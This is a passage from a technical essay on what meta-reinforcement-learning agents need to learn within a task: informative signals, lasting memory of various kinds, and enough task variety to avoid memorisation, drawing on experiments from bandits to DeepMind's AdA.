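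Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way. In Cheetah-Vel, a simulated robot has to run at a target speed that it can't observe. Its reward is the negative of the gap between its speed and the target, minus a small penalty for effort. A reward of −1 means its speed is off by 1 if it made no effort, but by only 0.8 if the effort penalty was 0.2. The agent must therefore know what it did to work out how far its speed is from the target. This fits the table, where the best version received both past actions and past rewards.

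A separate record of actions adds information only when the agent can't otherwise tell what it did, as on the two-armed machine. The agent controlling the robot hand received no record of its actions, but its observations included the movement of the fingertips.

### When an agent mistakes its own choice for evidence

A record of its actions helps an agent interpret what happened after them, but the agent's choice of action is not itself evidence about the task. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model can mistakenly treat it as evidence.

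The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, but the records don't include the prize's location. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about the prize's location, so it picks box 1 half the time. If it picks box 1 and then treats that choice as though the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although the true probability is still one half.

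In terms of Bayes' rule, the model has included a factor that it should have left out. After action $a$ and outcome $o$, the two updates are

$$\text{correct: } b'(m)\propto b(m)\,P(o\mid a,m)\qquad\text{mistaken: } b'(m)\propto b(m)\,P(a\mid m)\,P(o\mid a,m)$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $b'$ is the new one and $P(a\mid m)$ is the probability that the expert would choose $a$ in instance $m$.

A bandit with five arms shows how serious the mistake can be. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best by three, which lowers its probability from 20% to about 8%. But the expert is six times as likely to pick arm 3 when it is the best, so a model that treats its own pull as the expert's choice also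 multiplies the odds by six. The odds then double, and the probability rises to 33% even though the arm paid nothing.

In one of the sample runs from Ortega and colleagues, a model that made this mistake pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. Another run with the mistake settled on the best arm by chance. In all three runs with the correct update, the model tried several arms and mostly pulled the best one by the end. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the mistaken model gets stuck.

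Standard RL avoids this error because the agent learns from the consequences of its own choices. When an untrained agent picks arm 3 at random, that arm is best on only one machine in five, and training on reward reflects that proportion. The risk arises when a network learns to act from the records of someone who knew more than it does, such as the expert, who chose arm 3 mostly on machines where it was best. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the network choose its own actions in training while an expert shows what it would have done in the same position. They also note that the problem shrinks when observations are rich enough to identify the task, because the agent's choices can then do little to distort its inference about which task it faces.

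### Noisy, delayed and misleading signals

A signal can be useful however weak its correlation, but a weaker signal requires more experience, so the agent's time with each instance matters as much as the signal's strength. Wang and colleagues used two-armed machines whose good and bad arms paid out 90% and 10% of the time on easy machines, 75% and 25% on medium ones, and 60% and 40% on hard ones. An ideal reasoner needs one pull to be 90% sure which arm is better on an easy machine, about three on average on a medium one, and about 25 on a hard one. With five pulls per machine, an agent can learn a good deal about easy and medium machines but very little about hard ones.

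When reward is delayed, what the agent learns from it can depend on how the agent explores. Suppose an easy machine shows only the total payout after ten pulls, then allows ten more. If the agent pulls each arm five times, the total averages five whichever arm is good, so the agent learns nothing about which one it is. If it pulls the left arm ten times, the total averages nine if that arm is good and one if it isn't, so the total almost always shows which arm is good. Alternating between the arms is sensible when every payout is visible, but an agent that does so would have to learn a different way to explore here.

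The outer algorithm can cope with delayed rewards even when the inner algorithm does not receive them as input. In one of the tasks that Ni and colleagues tested, the agent has to pick up a key, for which it gets no reward, and use it much later to open a door. Their agent received only observations and opened the door 99.6% of the time. But the key opens the door in every episode, so the network could store that rule in its weights and only had to remember whether it had picked up the key.

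An agent that adapts to a misleading signal can do worse than one that ignores it. In the example of the two-armed machine with the hidden payout, if the bell reports the result correctly 80% of the time throughout training, an agent that stays after a ring and switches after silence earns an expected total of 1.19 over two pulls, compared with 1.32 for a perfect bell and 1.0 for an agent that ignores the bell. If the bell is wrong 80% of the time after training ends, the same agent's expected total falls to 0.81. With its weights fixed and no other evidence about the payout, the agent cannot detect that the bell has changed.

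## What kind of memory is needed, and can the environment supply it?

Evidence about a task instance helps an agent only if it lasts until the agent has to act on it. Throughout the task instance, the memory state must therefore hold enough of the history to recover the belief state, or at least the parts of it that affect the best action. This can take very little memory. On the two-armed machine, a single running count is enough, however many pulls the agent has made.

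Trained networks seem to keep something close to a belief state. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that, on several prediction and bandit tasks, trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other.

Researchers disagree about what kind of memory is enough for an agent to learn within a task. Wang and colleagues listed a recurrent network as a condition, Botvinick said that any memory would do, and Sharkey counts even the agent's surroundings as memory.

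### How long the memory has to last

Suppose a maze has two corridors, each 10 steps long, and a coin flip decides which one leads to the exit. The agent gets two runs in each maze. On the first run it has to guess. Half the time it reaches the exit in 10 steps, and half the time it walks to a dead end, comes back and takes the other corridor, for a total of 30 steps. The first run therefore averages 20 steps. An agent that keeps its memory needs 10 steps on the second run. If the training program wipes the memory between runs, the second run also takes 20 steps on average.

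The agent whose memory is wiped between runs still adapts within a run, because it remembers the dead end long enough to try the other corridor, but it can't adapt from one run to the next. The wipe also removes any reason to explore on the first run for the sake of the second, even if the outer algorithm adds up the reward from both.

Memory can also last too long, as when OpenAI's robot hand kept its memory after the physics had changed. The RL² set-up avoids stale beliefs by clearing the memory whenever a new task instance begins, but the agent then has to relearn any old instance that comes back.

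Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, studied this case with slot machines that had ten levers, one paying 90% of the time and the others 10%. Each machine displayed a barcode. The agent visited each of ten machines ten times, in random order, with ten pulls per visit. The researchers periodically reshuffled which barcode went with which high-paying lever, so the agent could not store the answers in its weights.

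Their agent used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, whose memory was wiped after every visit. Before each wipe, the agent saved a copy of the memory in a separate store, filed under the barcode. When a similar barcode appeared, it retrieved the copy and added it to the network's current activations. This agent earned far more reward than an ordinary LSTM, even one that received the barcode as an input. With the barcode, the ordinary LSTM could identify the machine, but it could not retain what it had learned about that machine on earlier visits.

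In a second experiment, the researchers replaced each barcode with a handwritten character, drawn differently at each visit. They froze the weights and measured how much reward the agent lost by pulling inferior levers. On a first visit, the agent did about as well as standard bandit algorithms, and it lost less on each later visit. The agent without the store did not improve across visits.

How the network received the stored information also mattered. When Ritter and colleagues fed it the retrieved copy as 50 extra inputs, the network did not learn to use the copy and performance fell to chance, even though the memory still held the right information. They think the extra numbers made it hard for the network to learn to use its last action and reward.

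### Four places to keep the past

An agent can keep information in recurrent activations, separate memory slots, a transformer's context or marks in its surroundings. These differ in how the agent learns during training what to store. To improve a recurrent memory, the outer algorithm has to trace the effect of an early activation through every intervening step, and the signal tends to shrink or grow uncontrollably. A transformer can connect a late step directly to an early one.

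| Memory state | What it holds | How far back it reaches | How training assigns credit through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent activations | A summary of fixed size, rewritten at every step | No fixed limit, but old information tends to fade | Back through every step in between |
| Separate slots | Saved states, each filed under a cue | Until the slots are cleared or overwritten | Through the step that retrieves the saved state |
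| Transformer context | A record of each past input | The length of the context | Directly from the later step to the earlier one |
| Marks in the environment | Whatever the agent's actions leave where it can see them | As long as the mark lasts and the agent can find it | Through reward alone, as for any other action |

A recurrent network has to filter information as it arrives, before later inputs reveal what is needed, whereas a transformer can keep everything that fits in its context and select from it later.

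### Remembering and assigning credit

A long memory doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to put useful things into it. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separate two lengths that earlier tests had often mixed together. The memory length is how far back the agent has to look to act well. The credit assignment length is how far ahead one has to look before the best action shows its advantage. If $G_n(h,a)$ is the expected total of the next $n$ rewards when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, the credit assignment length at that point is the smallest $n$ for which

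$$G_n(h,a^*)>G_n(h,a')\quad\text{for every worse action } a'$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in the long run. The informative eleventh lever in Wang and colleagues' bandit has a length of two. After one pull it looks worse than the other levers, but after two it is ahead, because the agent then knows which lever pays most.

To test the two lengths separately, Ni and colleagues built two versions of a T-shaped maze. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start whether the goal is to the left or right of a junction, walks down a long corridor and must turn the correct way at the end. The agent loses reward immediately for wrong steps in the corridor, so the only difficulty is remembering which way to turn. In the active version, the agent must take one step back from the starting point to see where the goal is, and that step brings reward only at the far end of the corridor.

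In the passive maze, agents with a transformer succeeded even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps. Agents with an LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where they scored below an agent that guesses at the junction. In the active maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The transformer had enough memory and still reached the junction, so the likely obstacle was learning that stepping back at the start was worthwhile. Transformers did help at around 100 steps, and adding layers improved their results there, but not in the longest mazes.

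These transformers were small, with one to four layers, and the 1,500-step figure comes from a very simple task. In a version with images and other rewards to collect, the transformer's success rate at long delays was only slightly better than the LSTM's and close to the one in three expected from guessing. On simulated robots that needed only a short memory, transformers usually needed more training data than LSTMs. A bigger memory therefore doesn't help when the agent needs little memory, and it may not be enough when the agent must first learn to find the information.

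### Does the memory have to be recurrent?

In the 2020 debate about Botvinick's interview, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked whether recurrence mattered at all. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, is a transformer with no recurrent state. Its predictions improve when its input contains examples of a task, even though its weights are frozen. Demski pointed out that it reconstructs whatever it has "learned" from the history at every step. He asked whether its lack of recurrence should count against it if it can do so much this way.

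Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that there is no real difference between a history and a recurrent state. The state is a function of the history and usually discards some of its information. A large enough network given the full history can therefore compute anything a recurrent network could have stored. Neither a GPT model given only one token (a word or part of a word) nor a recurrent network without its state could learn within a task.

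Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, objected that this holds only for agents with unlimited computing power. Her counterexample is a game built on a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

1. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits $x$.
2. Player B announces a string $y$.
3. Player B announces a second string $z$.
4. If $f(z)\neq y$, player A wins outright. Otherwise A's score is the fraction of bits on which $x$ and $z$ agree, and B wants that score to be low.

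Player B has to choose $z$ at random, since A could learn to match a predictable string. B's best plan is to pick $z$, announce $y=f(z)$, and then reveal $z$. A recurrent network can hold $z$ in its state between the two announcements. A transformer that picked $z$ while computing $y$ has only $y$ in its history when it has to reveal $z$, so it would have to invert $f$ to recover $z$.

Kosoy then found a way around her own example. If the game places random bits in the input, the transformer can use them to choose $z$. Because the bits stay in its history, it can recompute $z$ whenever it needs to. She noted that a transformer can use the same method to simulate any recurrent network that uses randomness, and conceded that transformers are no worse in this respect. Her example still shows that the history has to include everything the agent's earlier choices depended on, including its own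 random choices.

Another participant pointed out that, in practice, a recurrent network controls what goes into its memory, while GPT-3 doesn't control its history. An agent has more control when its own actions or written reasoning become part of its context.

Depth is a limit that the debate touched on only lightly. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) considers a state that changes with every input, $s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)$, where $f$ is now an ordinary update rule. In a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers. If each new state really depends on the one before, it must be computed in a higher layer, and the network eventually runs out of layers. A recurrent network can apply the same update indefinitely.

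For a hidden task variable that stays fixed, this limit may matter less than it seems. Taking logarithms of the belief update from earlier gives

$$\log b_t(m)=\log\rho(m)+\sum_{k<t}\log P(r_k,x_{k+1}\mid x_k,a_k,m)+c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the same for every instance $m$. Each term in the sum depends on a single step, and their order makes no difference. A transformer could compute all the terms side by side and add them up, without passing a state from step to step. The running count on the two-armed machine is a sum of this kind. If the hidden variable changes as the agent acts, like its position in a maze where many junctions look alike, the order matters and a shortcut may not exist.

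Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts exist for some updates and that some sequential problems need far fewer layers than steps. They add that training may not find a suitable network even when one has been proven to exist. Recurrence doesn't guarantee state tracking either. They say the most popular kind of recurrent design can't do it in general.

They also tried an everyday game similar to Kosoy's, asking a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It replied that the number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. The model could have avoided this contradiction without having a number in mind, by working out from its earlier answers which numbers were still possible. A version that reasons in text before answering chose 42, then answered "lower" when the guess was 42. These are single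 conversations, and other models may have had training against this error. Still, the second shows that a model can have the necessary information in its context and fail to use it.

So recurrence isn't necessary in principle, and Wang and colleagues' condition is too narrow. The agent needs access to the relevant history and enough computation to turn it into a belief, and an architecture can lack either.

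### A clock made of eye movements

Sharkey goes further and argues that an agent may not need any internal memory. He cites *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, in which Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to measure a length of time and then reproduce it.

The agent looks at a screen and moves its gaze in small steps, starting from a cross in the centre. A target appears elsewhere on the screen. A red flash marks the start of an interval and a yellow flash marks its end. The agent must then wait equally long before looking at the target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval. The interval varies randomly from trial to trial, between 10 and 100 frames (roughly 0.17 to 1.7 seconds).

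One agent had an LSTM and the other was purely feedforward. The feedforward agent's action depended only on the current image, so it had no internal way to tell how long ago the red flash had appeared. The LSTM agent learned the task almost perfectly and could also reproduce intervals it had never met in training. To the researchers' surprise, the feedforward agent learned the task too, though more slowly. Its timing varied more, the intervals it produced were biased towards the average when the target was very short or very long, and it did worse on new intervals.

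The two agents kept time in different ways. In the LSTM, overall activity rose steadily between the flashes and fell back after the second one. The agent kept its gaze near the centre until the second flash, then moved it steadily so as to reach the target at the right time. The feedforward agent began moving its gaze along a fixed path at the first flash. At the second flash, it left that path from wherever it was and followed another one to the target. Since the image depends on where the agent is looking, its gaze position indicated how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the way insects such as termites coordinate through traces in their environment.

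Another test concerned how hard such a memory is to learn. The agents had trained on stretches of 100 steps. When the researchers split these into chunks of ten to calculate the reward updates, the feedforward agent got much worse and the LSTM agent did not. The LSTM could still pass a training signal back through its activations. Training cannot trace a gradient through the screen, so the feedforward agent depended on reward to connect an early eye movement with a success many steps later.

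An LSTM with fixed random weights did as well as the trained one. A random recurrent network already carries some trace of how long ago an event occurred, so the rest of the agent only had to learn to read it. For a simple quantity like elapsed time, RL doesn't always have to shape the memory itself, although Botvinick's version of the conditions suggests that it does.

### Could the surroundings support an inner algorithm?

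In his post for Conjecture, Sharkey infers that large enough agents might learn sophisticated inner algorithms that use a rich environment as their memory. He calls this speculation and says such memories are harder to learn because training can't differentiate through them.

The timing experiment supports the first step of this inference. The interval was hidden by the time the agent had to act on it, and the agent stored it outside itself without being told to. But it stored only one number, for a few seconds at most, in a place that was always in view. It did not use rewards to work out what to do, because the rule of waiting for the same time again held in every trial and could be stored in the weights. The experiment also does not show that the agent carried information from one trial to the next.

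A memoryless agent could do more in an environment that let it record past results by where it stands. Suppose the two-armed machine is in a room with a row of numbered tiles. After each pull, a light shows whether the machine paid, and the light goes out when the agent moves. The agent starts on tile 0. It steps up one tile after any result that favours the left arm and down one after any result that favours the right. It pulls the left arm on tile 0 or above and the right arm on lower tiles. Its tile number then equals the running count from the two-armed example. If steps carry no penalty and the row is long enough, a fixed rule that chooses each action from the current observation alone is therefore Bayes-optimal.

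So an environment can in principle hold everything a bandit algorithm needs, but it is much less certain that training would find this rule. As with the eleventh lever, the outer algorithm has to find two behaviors together, here moving to the right tile and choosing an arm based on the tile. For a task with many hidden variables, the agent would need many such marks and a way to visit them.

Recent work doesn't close this gap. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince et al., 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows a reader that she has been on that page before. The paper proves that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about the next observation, because the artifact makes the removed one redundant.

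They then trained agents without internal memory to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, where each agent saw only the cells around it. When a shortest path to the goal was visible, a simple agent with 16 weights per action received more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. Without a visible path, agents of this type needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal.

In these experiments, "memory" means the number of weights the agent needs, not a record of what has happened in the current task. The goal stayed in one place and the weights kept changing, so the agent had no hidden task variable to infer, and the experiments did not test an inner algorithm. The researchers had also drawn the fixed paths themselves. A path left by random wandering and a set of geometric landmarks each helped some agents, which suggests that part of the benefit came from making places easier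 to tell apart.

Another of their experiments comes closer to Sharkey's idea. The agent left a trail that gradually faded, and it was not directly rewarded for making or following one. With 256 weights per action, an agent that could see its trail did at least as well as a larger agent that couldn't. The evidence was weaker at 400 weights. The result covers only simple linear agents, because a standard deep RL agent, which trains on stored past experience, could not learn a good policy while the trail kept changing. Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents can learn to leave marks deliberately for later use. They cite work from the late 1990s in which designers gave agents explicit memory states to set through their actions.

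The problem from the two-corridor maze also applies to marks in the environment. If the end of an episode resets the surroundings as well as the agent's position, the marks vanish and the agent starts the next episode with no record of earlier ones, just as it would if its memory were wiped. A memoryless agent could then adapt within an episode but not across episodes, unless it could write somewhere the reset doesn't erase, as a language-model agent does when it keeps notes in a file.

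## How varied must the training tasks be?

An agent with informative observations and a lasting memory has no reason to use them if one fixed policy does well on every training task. The same observation must therefore call for different actions in different task instances. There must also be enough tasks that learning a general procedure works better than memorising each one, or the agent may adapt only to tasks it has met before. The published lists of conditions include "interrelated tasks" or "a distribution of tasks", but they don't specify how the tasks must differ or how many there must be.

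Two tasks are enough to make the best action differ between tasks, as on the two-armed machine, where the good arm is either the left or the right. But the agent trains on both versions, so its success doesn't show how well it would do on a machine with different odds.

### When the input gives the task away

Suppose training uses ten two-armed slot machines, each with a visible serial number and a good arm that never changes. The agent can memorise in its weights which arm is good for each serial number, and pull that arm from the start. This earns more reward than finding the good arm by trial and error, so training favours memorising. On an eleventh machine the memorised answers are useless, and an agent that has learned to ignore payouts does no better than chance.

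Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied this problem in networks that learn from correct answers. They call tasks mutually exclusive when no single model can solve them all without task-specific data. In their main example, a network must estimate from a picture how far an object has turned from its reference position. Each object has its own reference position, and the network also receives some pictures of the object labelled with the correct angles. It needs these examples when the object is unfamiliar. But training used only 50 objects, which the network could tell apart by sight, so it could memorise their reference positions and ignore the examples.

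The researchers tested this with 15 new objects. One of their methods, a conditional neural process, keeps its weights fixed and condenses the examples into a summary. Its mean squared error on the new objects was 8.48. Adding a penalty on how much information the weights could hold about the training tasks cut the error to 2.89. Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, reduced it only to 6.86. Models that memorised had lower training error than models that used the examples, so choosing a model by training error alone would have meant choosing one that memorised.

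A simpler experiment isolates the cause. The network had to predict points on a wave after seeing a few others, and the wave's height varied from task to task. Two meta-learning methods solved this easily until Yin and colleagues added an input that identified the height. Both methods then learned to ignore the example points and did badly when the test included new heights and random identifiers.

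The same reasoning applies to RL, because it depends only on whether experience gives the agent information that the current observation doesn't. Ritter and colleagues kept reshuffling their barcodes for this reason.

### How many tasks before memorising gives way?

If nothing in the input identifies the task, the network has to use its experience. But it can still memorise the training tasks and use experience only to work out which one it is facing. This strategy follows from the belief calculation. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes starts with a belief that gives each of them a probability of one in a thousand and every other maze a probability of zero, so the Bayes-optimal policy for that distribution would treat a new maze as one of the thousand.

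Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested when transformers depart from this ideal. Each of their tasks was a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. An example consisted of eight inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and an output $y=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ plus noise, and the network had to predict the next output from up to 15 earlier examples. The researchers drew $D$ lists at random and used only those in training. They then compared the network with two ideal predictors, which estimate $\mathbf{w}$ as follows:

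$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{memorise}}=\sum_{i=1}^{D} b(\mathbf{w}^{(i)})\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}\qquad\quad \hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{generalise}}=(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$$

The memorising predictor averages the $D$ training lists, weighting each by its posterior probability $b$ given the examples. The generalising predictor, ridge regression, allows for every possible list. It calculates its estimate from the inputs $\mathbf{X}$, the outputs $\mathbf{y}$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ ($\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix), without using the training lists.

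With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression. When the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, longer training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, longer training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error.

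The threshold depended on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. For a larger transformer, it rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to roughly 65,000 when Raventós and colleagues lengthened the hidden lists from 8 numbers to 32.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change in image classification. They made tasks out of a collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels, with a different scramble and shuffle for each task. The network saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to classify the next. They observed three phases as the number of training tasks grew:

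- With few tasks, the network memorised them all and did not improve as it saw more examples.
- With more tasks, it improved as it saw examples, but only on tasks from training.
- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks, including ones made from pictures of clothing.

The first phase resembles the problem with the 50 objects, because a scrambled image can itself reveal which task it comes from. Kirsch and colleagues overcame this by using too many tasks to memorise, which made the examples useful even though the input still revealed the task. Training on many tasks and hiding the task's identity can therefore partly substitute for each other.

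Adding tasks also made training harder. Progress often stalled, for about 35,000 steps in one run, before the network suddenly began to learn from examples. More tasks made the stall longer, and some runs were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Using the same label order in a fraction of each training batch could remove the stall by giving the network something easy to memorise first.

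### Why there is no single threshold

Memorising has a lower training error, so it is puzzling that networks ever do anything else. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. They describe a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor, whose weights $P$ change during training:

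$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta C(D)$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training and $D$ is the number of tasks. $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in training error, and $\Delta C$ is its extra complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

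Adding tasks favours generalising because a memorising predictor must store each one, which increases $\Delta C$, but more training favours memorising because the first term grows with $N$ while the second stays the same. A network can therefore learn a general procedure early in training and later switch to recognising the training tasks. The researchers observed this reversal at intermediate numbers of tasks. Wider networks memorised more readily, which the researchers attribute to a smaller penalty on complexity.

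The formula has only three fitted constants, and it closely predicted the networks' outputs in three kinds of task, including linear regression. But its complexity measure only roughly approximates how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement, and the researchers chose settings in which two predictors explain most of the networks' behaviour.

Raventós and colleagues reported that extra training above the threshold only brings the network closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, because they observed a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. They argue that the apparent threshold depends partly on training time, but allow that the drift could take almost forever if there are so many tasks that the memorising and generalising predictors give nearly the same answers.

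All the networks in these four papers learned by prediction, with correct answers available in training. None of them learned by RL.

### Recognising an environment or learning it

Research on world models is closer to RL. A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways such a network can improve as it gathers experience. In environment recognition, the network stores a model of each training environment in its weights and uses experience to select among these models. In environment learning, it builds its predictions from the experience itself.

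Each method's error in a new environment has an upper bound. The bound for recognition has two parts: the error from picking the wrong stored model, which shrinks with experience, and the mismatch between the new environment and the closest stored one, which does not. The bound for learning has no mismatch term. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of experience, but it starts higher when the environment has more possible observations, states and actions.

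The researchers predict which method training will produce by comparing the methods' upper bounds on error in the training environments, where the mismatch is close to zero. More environments make recognition harder but do not affect learning, whereas more complex environments make learning harder. Many simple environments should therefore favour learning, and a few complex ones should favour recognition. This prediction is only a guide, because a method with a higher upper bound can still have a lower actual error, and the derivation assumes that experience covers all states and actions evenly.

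The first experiment used a cart that balances a pole, with gravity, masses and pole length varying between versions of the task. A model trained on four versions predicted those four well and new ones much worse. An earlier checkpoint of the same model did better on new versions, as the trade-off between error and complexity would suggest. The best predictions on new versions came from a model trained on 8,000 versions drawn from a wide range. The range mattered as well as the number, since a model trained on 8,000 versions from a narrow range did only about as well as one trained on 16 from the wide range.

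The second experiment used procedurally generated mazes. The training sets all had 320 million images but differed in the number of mazes and the length of each recorded walk. The table gives the quality of the predicted next image in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

| Training set | Familiar mazes, after 10,000 steps | New mazes, after 1 step | New mazes, after 10,000 steps |
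|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, long walks | 25.05 | 16.37 | 24.65 |
| 128 mazes, long walks | 26.00 | 17.54 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes, short walks | 20.48 | 18.45 | 20.31 |
| 128 mazes, short walks | 21.77 | 18.01 | 19.63 |

With long walks, the model trained on 128 mazes did better in familiar mazes than in new ones, while the model trained on 32,000 did almost as well in new mazes as in familiar ones. The model trained on 32,000 made worse predictions at first but overtook the other within ten steps. This result also depended on the long walks, because the model trained on 32,000 mazes with short walks improved much less. When Wang, Chen and colleagues shuffled some of the earlier observations, performance dropped more for the model trained on 32,000 mazes with long walks than for the one trained on 128, which suggests that it relied more on what it had just seen.

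These results are about prediction, and a policy may need much less information. If one way of moving the cart balances every pole in the range, an agent can do well without learning the pole's length, but a world model needs the length to predict the pole's motion. A number of environments that is enough to make a world model learn within a task may therefore not be enough for a policy.

### An RL agent with billions of tasks

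Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) tested the role of task variety in RL with an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They trained AdA in simulated 3D worlds, and its inputs were a first-person camera view, its goal, its last action and its last reward. Each task combined a world with a game, which set the goal and the rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and a purple cube appear in their place. The designers could hide some or all of the rules, in which case the agent had to experiment. The task space contains more than $10^{40}$ tasks.

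In training, the agent had one to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between attempts, but the agent kept its memory. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the agent 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. On more than 80% of these tasks, its score on the last attempt rose with the number of attempts it was given. Videos of the agent on hand-designed tasks show it trying different combinations of objects, finding one that worked, and then repeating it more efficiently.

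The agent also improved about as fast as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Humans solved a few tasks that the agent could not. In one, the player had to use one object to move another, a situation that almost never arose in training.

The researchers then varied the training conditions one at a time. They used a single random starting point for each comparison because they had seen little variation between runs.

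**Number of tasks.** Bauer and colleagues compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games). Training on the larger pool gave higher scores on new tasks, especially those where the agent did worst. The larger of two networks benefited more, which they take as a sign that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool. This agrees with the finding that wider transformers memorise more readily.

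**Choice of tasks.** Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. One method compared the agent's score on each task with the score of a policy that did nothing, and kept only the tasks that looked useful. Another kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score. Both did much better than random sampling, and the archive did best, particularly when the agent had many attempts. The best results therefore depended on the order and frequency of the tasks as well as their variety. Order and frequency had also mattered when Kirsch and colleagues gave their network something easy to memorise.

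Scores rose as the agent's effective memory grew from 600 to 4,200 steps, and the gains were larger with more attempts. When training allowed at most six attempts per task, the agent stopped improving after about 13. A longer memory alone did not prolong the improvement, because training with so few attempts had given the agent no practice in using it. Raising the maximum to 24 let the agent improve for longer, and a longer memory then helped further.

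### What is known about thresholds under RL

The AdA experiments show that more tasks help an RL agent, but they don't show how few would be enough. Even the smaller pool had 200 million tasks, and the comparison didn't include a pool small enough for adaptation to fail. The amount of variety also depends on whether one counts tasks or games, since those 200 million tasks contained only 50,000 different games. An agent that has memorised a game's rules may have nothing new to learn when the same game appears in a new world.

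In older RL experiments, agents learned to adapt from far fewer tasks. The eleven-lever machine from 2016 had only ten instances, one for each position of the best lever. All ten could appear in training, so the agent only had to identify which one it faced. Duan and colleagues trained an agent on only 1,000 mazes, and it adapted to new ones. This is far fewer than the 8,192 tasks in the image experiment, so the thresholds from the prediction experiments can't be minimum requirements for RL.

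Transfer is harder when there are fewer kinds of training task. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes Meta-World, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, which provides either 10 or 45 kinds of task for training and five others for testing. The positions of objects and goals vary within each kind, so an agent can train on many versions of opening a drawer but only a few kinds of problem. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports a 35.8% success rate for RL² on the five test tasks after training on ten kinds for 350 million steps.

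Newer methods do better on the same benchmark. *METTA* (2026) combines meta-RL with a longer memory, and its success rate on unseen kinds of Meta-World task was up to about 40% higher than that of competing methods. Its internal representations of new tasks were close to those of related training tasks. The paper interprets this as generalisation beyond memorisation, though an agent that recognised the nearest familiar kind of task could show the same pattern. The higher success rate suggests that the number of tasks an agent needs depends on the training method as well as on the tasks.

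*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the number of training tasks. A standard agent without a planning component matched the paper's planning agent on unfamiliar tasks only when it trained on a different task in every episode. The experiment measured how well the agents did on new tasks, not whether they improved during them, so it doesn't show how many training tasks an agent needs to develop an inner learning algorithm.

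The prediction experiments therefore suggest some tendencies for RL, but give no usable figure for how varied the tasks must be. More tasks and a wider range should favour a general procedure, while larger networks should favour memorising. The AdA results support the first prediction and are consistent with the second. The effect of longer training is less certain, because none of these RL experiments tested whether an agent that can learn new tasks loses that ability if it keeps training on a fixed set.

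## Are the ingredients enough?

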